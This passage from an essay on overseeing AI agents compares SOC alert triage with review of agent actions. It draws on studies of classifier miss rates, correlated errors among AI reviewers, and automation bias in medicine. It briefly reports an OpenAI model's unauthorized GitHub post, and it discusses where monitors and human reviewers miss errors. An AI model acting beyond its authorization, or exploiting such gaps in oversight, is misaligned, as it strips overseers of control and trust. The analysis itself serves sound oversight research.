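Agents act faster than people can read. In Anthropic's data from early 2026, a typical stretch of work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but one in 1,000 lasted more than 45 minutes. In agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, some human involvement was apparent in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

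A company can make its agent wait, but a SOC can't pause an intruder. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. Speed therefore makes oversight harder mainly for companies that choose to let agents run unattended.

Most agent actions can also be undone, which makes oversight easier. Of nearly a million actions that Anthropic sampled, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible ones, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions from limited context, so the figure is approximate. A reviewer who finds a bad edit an hour late can usually restore the file, but a SOC analyst can't retrieve stolen data. But restoring a system doesn't always undo the effects outside it. OpenAI closed its model's unauthorized GitHub post after others had already read it.

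If irreversible actions are this rare, a company could require human approval only for them and give reviewers much more time for each. This works only if someone can recognize these actions beforehand.

### Machine reviewers between the AI and the person

Machine reviewers, such as OpenAI's monitor and Anthropic's classifier, don't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the classifier's block rate stayed flat through long sessions, unlike the human testers' rate. Developers can also improve machine reviewers quickly. The AI safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across those examples and a second set that Anthropic never saw. But *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a miss rate significantly higher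 than the 17% Anthropic had reported, particularly because the classifier didn't check edits to files.

As with two people checking a biometric match, a second machine reviewer adds less if it misses the same things as the first. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap for alert triage in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They replayed four days of recorded network activity through a SIEM and had five kinds of AI agent investigate 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. One kind made a few searches and then decided, one searched step by step, one took a majority vote of three investigations, and two reviewed their own decisions in different ways. All five used GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, so newer models might miss fewer attacks.

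The best of the five approaches missed 91 attacks, or 40%. All five caught only 32 attacks, and all five missed the same 26. If their misses had been independent, about nine attacks would have escaped all five, according to a calculation from the published results. Escalating an alert whenever any approach flagged it would have caught 199 attacks, but would also have sent people 143 harmless alerts. People who read only the escalated alerts would never have seen the other 26 attacks. If they had also checked the closed alerts, they would have found that all five AI investigations agreed, which might have discouraged a closer look.

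Many of the misses followed a search that found nothing. The step-by-step approach dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts when every search found nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned records. Self-review introduced more errors than it fixed. One approach corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and the other corrected 25 but changed 132.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent investigates and proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's private reasoning, and a third decides. It used the same model but missed only seven attacks. It caught 23 of the 26 attacks that all five earlier approaches had missed, so those misses were not a fixed limit of the model.

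But the improvement in catching attacks doesn't seem to come from the added reviewers. They changed 31 verdicts, all correctly, but each change dismissed a false alarm, and they caught none of the seven missed attacks. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the investigating agent alone caught as many attacks as the full system. The agent had instructions to try other searches after an empty result and not to treat missing evidence as a sign that an alert was harmless, which probably explains much of the gain.

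The test was also easier than it looks, because two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones in the sample. Escalating every alert from those rules would have caught 98% of the attacks with no false alarms, which is better than any of the AI systems did. In a second test, on 337 alerts from a different scenario, the new system caught 19 of 20 attacks. It missed the other because the investigating agent searched too narrowly and both reviewers accepted the incomplete evidence. The researchers didn't test whether human analysts would have noticed the gap.

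Using different models might reduce the number of errors that they all miss. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71, and the reviewers together caught 93. The seven that they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. He didn't measure false alarms, which would also increase with more reviewers.

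Using a second supplier doesn't guarantee independence, though. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer make more similar mistakes, and so do more accurate models. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found about as much correlation between providers as within them when models judged other models' answers. Giving the second reviewer different evidence may matter more. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that an AI judge's success depended more on how it was connected to the task than on which model did the judging.

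People may be most useful for finding what is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that AI judges of clinical notes were especially poor at noticing omissions. It cites a separate study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as factual errors, but only a quarter to a third of either. Adding a physician would therefore still leave most omissions in place.

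### Evidence from medicine and other fields

Studies outside security show much the same pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. But in the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. Similarly, the reviewers in the soldier-spotting experiment would have lowered the accuracy of a very reliable program.

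The results varied widely between studies, so these averages don't predict how a particular team will perform. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples. The averages measure overall performance, which can rise even if people accept most of the AI's mistakes.

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues studied those mistakes directly in a mammogram experiment, giving 27 radiologists suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% for inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% for very experienced ones. Both drops are steeper than the one in Microsoft's phishing trial. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the figures may not apply to ordinary practice.

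Explanations don't reliably protect people from bad AI advice in medicine either. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomized study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations didn't significantly help. Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over unaided people in studies where the AI gave explanations. Both can be true because an explanation may help people use good advice without helping them reject bad advice.

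Disuse also occurs in medicine. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists in which an AI model outperformed 78% of them on one measure of accuracy. Giving the radiologists the model's output did not improve their performance on average, because they gave it too little weight. Under-reliance may even be more common than over-reliance across fields, according to a systematic review cited in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026).

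Adding another qualified person doesn't always help. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which neither the lawyer who filed the citations nor the trial court noticed that the cited cases didn't exist. The trial court relied on those cases in an order that an appeal court later overturned. The SOC pattern therefore also occurs outside security, but the size of the effect varies too much to use a SOC's catch rate as an estimate for other work.

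### A warning or a poor comparison

SOC analysts have several advantages over people who supervise frontier agents. They review alerts for a living, can consult logs the detector didn't write, and could do most of the work by hand. The detector also isn't trying to get past them. Yet even with an honest AI agent and emails they could judge well unaided, the analysts in Microsoft's trial missed almost half of the attacks the agent had wrongly passed. Review should be even weaker without these advantages. This is the best argument for treating the SOC as a warning, and the evidence from medicine supports it.

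This argument rests on limited evidence from SOCs. Most of it comes from interviews and breach inquiries, and the phishing result comes from a single trial in which analysts couldn't escalate doubtful emails. Many other failures had causes that an AI company could fix, such as missing information or unclear authority.

The case against the comparison starts with the AI developer's greater control. A SOC can't control the intruders it defends against, and often can't change its detector. An AI developer can limit what its agent can do, make it wait, record its actions and retrain it after a mistake. Most of the agent's actions are reversible, and machines can already do the most repetitive checking better than the average user. Human review is then one safeguard among several, so a low catch rate might do little harm.

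A developer may not use these powers, however. In July 2026 OpenAI had its agents' plain-language messages, but nobody read them in time. A company that buys an agent has fewer of these powers. It can restrict the agent's permissions, but it usually can't retrain the model and may not see its full reasoning. For such a company, the SOC is a fairly close comparison whenever an employee approves finished work based on the agent's own account. It is a much poorer comparison for safeguards that don't depend on anyone noticing an error, such as never giving the agent the password to the payroll system.
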